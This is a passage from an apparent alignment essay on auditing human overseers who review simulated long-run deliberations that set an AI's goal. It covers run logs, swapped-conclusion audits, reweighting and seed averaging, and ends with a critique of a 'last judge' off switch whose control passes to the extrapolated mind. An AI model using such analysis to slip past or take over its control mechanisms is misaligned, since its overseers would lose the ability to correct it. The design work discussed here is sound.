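The designers can't check any of these limits unless they know how many runs took place. A log should record the snapshot, seed and opening message of every run, and the software should not start a run until its entry exists. Otherwise an overseer could try runs in private and record only the one they wanted to keep. Any test the run failed, the reviewer's reasons and any conclusion the run reached should be added later. Each entry can also contain a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so a missing entry is easy to detect.

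After 1,000 runs in the single-review example, the log would list 100 discarded runs that concluded F and 200 that concluded U. This difference suggests that the overseer is biased but doesn't prove it, since corrupt runs might reach U more often.

The designers can find out more by letting a random tenth of the flagged runs continue and having independent examiners study them later. The selection should be random because an overseer would be tempted to spare the runs that looked harmless. In the example, it would include about 10 F runs and 20 U runs. About 2 of the F runs and 12 of the U runs would turn out to be sound, which suggests that the overseer has been discarding U runs on weaker evidence. With so few runs, however, the true share of sound runs among the flagged U runs could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

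The continued runs can be used only for information, or they can also count towards the result. If they count, the corrupt share of the surviving runs rises from 5.7% to 7.7%. In return, a conclusion that the overseer always rejects still has a one-in-ten chance of being kept, which matters for correcting the results later.

A complete log also contains the arguments that did the most damage to people who spent years considering them. Most auditors need only counts and dates, so the designers can seal the arguments and give very few people access.

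### Reporting the whole range of conclusions

The usual plan is to take one surviving run and make its conclusion the AI's goal. If 57% of surviving runs conclude F and 43% conclude U, the AI will probably get the goal F, with nothing to show how close the result was. A report on all the runs would show the split. It should give the range of conclusions both before any rollback and after, because a large difference between the two is a warning sign.

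In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) uses *spread* to mean how unpredictable the result of someone's reflection is. When spread and inconsistency are too high, he wants a young AI to leave the question open instead of guessing, and to call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down.

Yudkowsky also suggests requiring less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves had an 80% chance of attaching huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand, that might not justify filling everyone's life with cheesecake, but it would probably be a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecake that exists. An AI could treat the deliberators' disagreements the same way. If the deliberators in most runs concluded F but those in a substantial minority found F monstrous, the AI would have a reason to avoid doing anything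 irreversible.

The designers need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a conclusion that appears in one run out of a hundred. If each run lasts five centuries, that is 150,000 years of simulated life. The full range also includes the corrupt runs, which can distort it badly if they make up a fifth of the total and mostly lean the same way.

Giving every run a share of the decision is more dangerous than reporting its conclusion. In a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with identifying a problem for plans in which representatives of different views bargain over the future. Suppose the representatives know that if they fail to agree, a lottery will make one of them dictator. If 1% of them sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good, the others may give up everything to avoid that 1%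 risk. A few deliberators who had become cruel could exploit the same arrangement.

### An audit with swapped conclusions

The designers can use an experiment to separate an overseer's bias from real differences between runs, which they can't do from the log. They first prepare 100 records of sound deliberation and make two versions of each, one ending in F and the other in U. The two versions should contain the same number of objections, equally good replies and equally calm behaviour. Some of the reasoning has to change along with the conclusion, because changing only the last page would produce an argument that doesn't lead to its conclusion. People who favour F and people who favour U should both check that the versions are equally sound.

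This produces 200 transcripts, half for each conclusion. No overseer sees both versions of the same record, and the designers mix the transcripts with real cases, because overseers who recognize an audit may behave unusually well.

Suppose the overseers reject 5 of the 100 that end in F and 30 of the 100 that end in U. The difference is 25 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.05 × 0.95/100 + 0.30 × 0.70/100) ≈ 0.051,

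so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 to 35 points. If the conclusion made no difference, a gap this large would occur only a few times in a million audits. The calculation treats the 200 decisions as independent. If four overseers make fifty decisions each, the true uncertainty is larger, because one very strict person could produce much of the gap.

This audit is too small to reliably detect a weaker bias. If overseers reject 5% of sound F runs and 10% of sound U runs, the audit has only about a one in four chance of showing a statistically significant difference. Yet that bias would give F 63% of the results after ten reviews. The designers would need about 870 transcripts for an 80% chance of detecting it. A clean result from 200 transcripts offers little reassurance if the overseers will review the deliberation many times.

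### Giving rejected conclusions their weight back

Once the designers know the acceptance rates, they can correct for the selection. In the single-review example, the overseer keeps 80% of all F runs and 60% of all U runs. Each surviving run should therefore count as 1 divided by the acceptance rate for its conclusion. Out of 1,000 runs, 500 of each kind, the correction is:

- F: 400 survivors × 1/0.80 = 500
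- U: 300 survivors × 1/0.60 = 500

The correction restores the original 50:50 split without readmitting any discarded runs. Corrupt runs then carry about 6% of the weight, compared with 20% among the 1,000 runs before review.

If the log records every discarded run's conclusion, the designers can read the 50:50 split directly from it. Reweighting is more useful when the overseer stops flagged runs before they reach a conclusion, because the designers then have to estimate the rates from an audit.

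The audit measures something slightly different because it uses only sound transcripts. Weighting by its acceptance rates of 95% and 70% would put F at 49.6%, which is near enough. These may be the better rates to use. Suppose sound runs divide equally between F and U, but 90% of corrupt runs conclude F, giving F 58% of all runs. Weighting by the overall acceptance rates restores that 58%, which includes the effect of the corruption. Weighting by the audit's rates gives 52%, much closer to the 50% among sound runs.

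Errors in the rates multiply over repeated reviews. Given the uncertainty from the 200 transcripts, the corrected share of F after one review is between about 47% and 53%. After ten reviews with a return to the beginning each time, each U survivor has to count as much as eighteen F survivors, and the corrected share of F could be anywhere from 22% to 78%. The designers would need about 20,000 transcripts to be as precise as they were after one review, so preventing the selection is much easier than correcting it afterwards.

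Reweighting fails for a conclusion that the overseer never accepts, because no runs that reach it survive to be weighted. Letting a random tenth of flagged runs count avoids this, because some of those runs then survive, each with a weight of 10.

The designers may also not know the acceptance rate, because they can't write an audit transcript for a conclusion nobody has imagined. A single rate for U can hide differences within it. Suppose half the U runs are moderate and half radical, and the overseer accepts 90% of the moderate ones and 30% of the radical ones. The average is 60%, so the formula gives U its correct total, but moderate runs now make up three-quarters of that total rather than half.

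This kind of correction needs many surviving runs, but the AI may need only one goal. The designers could instead hold a lottery after the review, in which a clerk discards one in four surviving F runs at random. F and U then each have a 60% chance of surviving both stages, and the first run to do so is a fair draw between them. In this example, the lottery raises the average number of runs per result from 1.43 to 1.67. After ten reviews, however, the clerk would have to discard 17 of every 18 surviving F runs, and it would take about 165 attempts to get one result. Most designers would find it hard to justify ending so many sound deliberations for statistical balance.

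### When nobody runs the deliberation

If the deliberation exists only as a mathematical definition, as in Christiano's construction, some of the remedies are still available and a few become easier.

The designers have to fix the rules in advance anyway, so they can limit rollbacks by adding a number to an instruction. The definition can also specify that a simulated reviewer receives the record without its conclusion, and no clerk is involved who could reveal it by mistake. But nobody will notice if the rest of the record reveals the conclusion.

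Covering the full range of conclusions is also cheap to write down. In place of one run, the definition can take the average over a billion seeds:

U = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N)/N,

where uᵢ is the score that run i gives to an outcome. Each score should lie between 0 and 1, or one deranged deliberator who reported a score of a trillion could outweigh everyone else. An AI may also find the average easier to estimate than the result of one particular run, just as the share of heads in a million coin tosses is easier to predict than the next toss. However, if the AI decides to simulate the runs in detail, a billion seeds could mean a billion people.

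The discarded runs have definite results even if nobody ever computes them. A definition could count them and calculate the acceptance rates exactly, provided it includes a rule for sorting conclusions into kinds. This would correct a bias that the designers had foreseen, but it wouldn't let anyone look at the figures, notice something odd, and stop.

The designers have to run the swapped-conclusion audit beforehand, on living people. If the definition uses a simulated copy of a particular person as the overseer, they can give that person the 200 transcripts and choose someone else if the results are bad. The transcripts would have to come from people who thought for weeks rather than centuries, so the audit might miss a bias that appears only with stranger conclusions.

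A definition that tests only one stretch at a time also needs a check on the whole process. *Values determined by “stopping” properties* argues that if a process for extrapolating human values uses only local tests to decide when to stop, nothing limits how far the values can move or how bad they can become. A committee watching a real simulation might notice that fifty acceptable steps had produced an appalling result, but a fixed rule won't detect this without such a check.

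The designers could give a simulated person a single veto at the end. *The proposal to add a last judge to an AI* criticizes the idea that such an off switch makes it less urgent to work out what an AI should aim at. Even if the switch works, control of it passes to whatever mind the extrapolation produces. An early snapshot of a person the designers have already audited would be a safer choice than a judge who had also spent centuries in reflection, though the snapshot would be more easily shocked.
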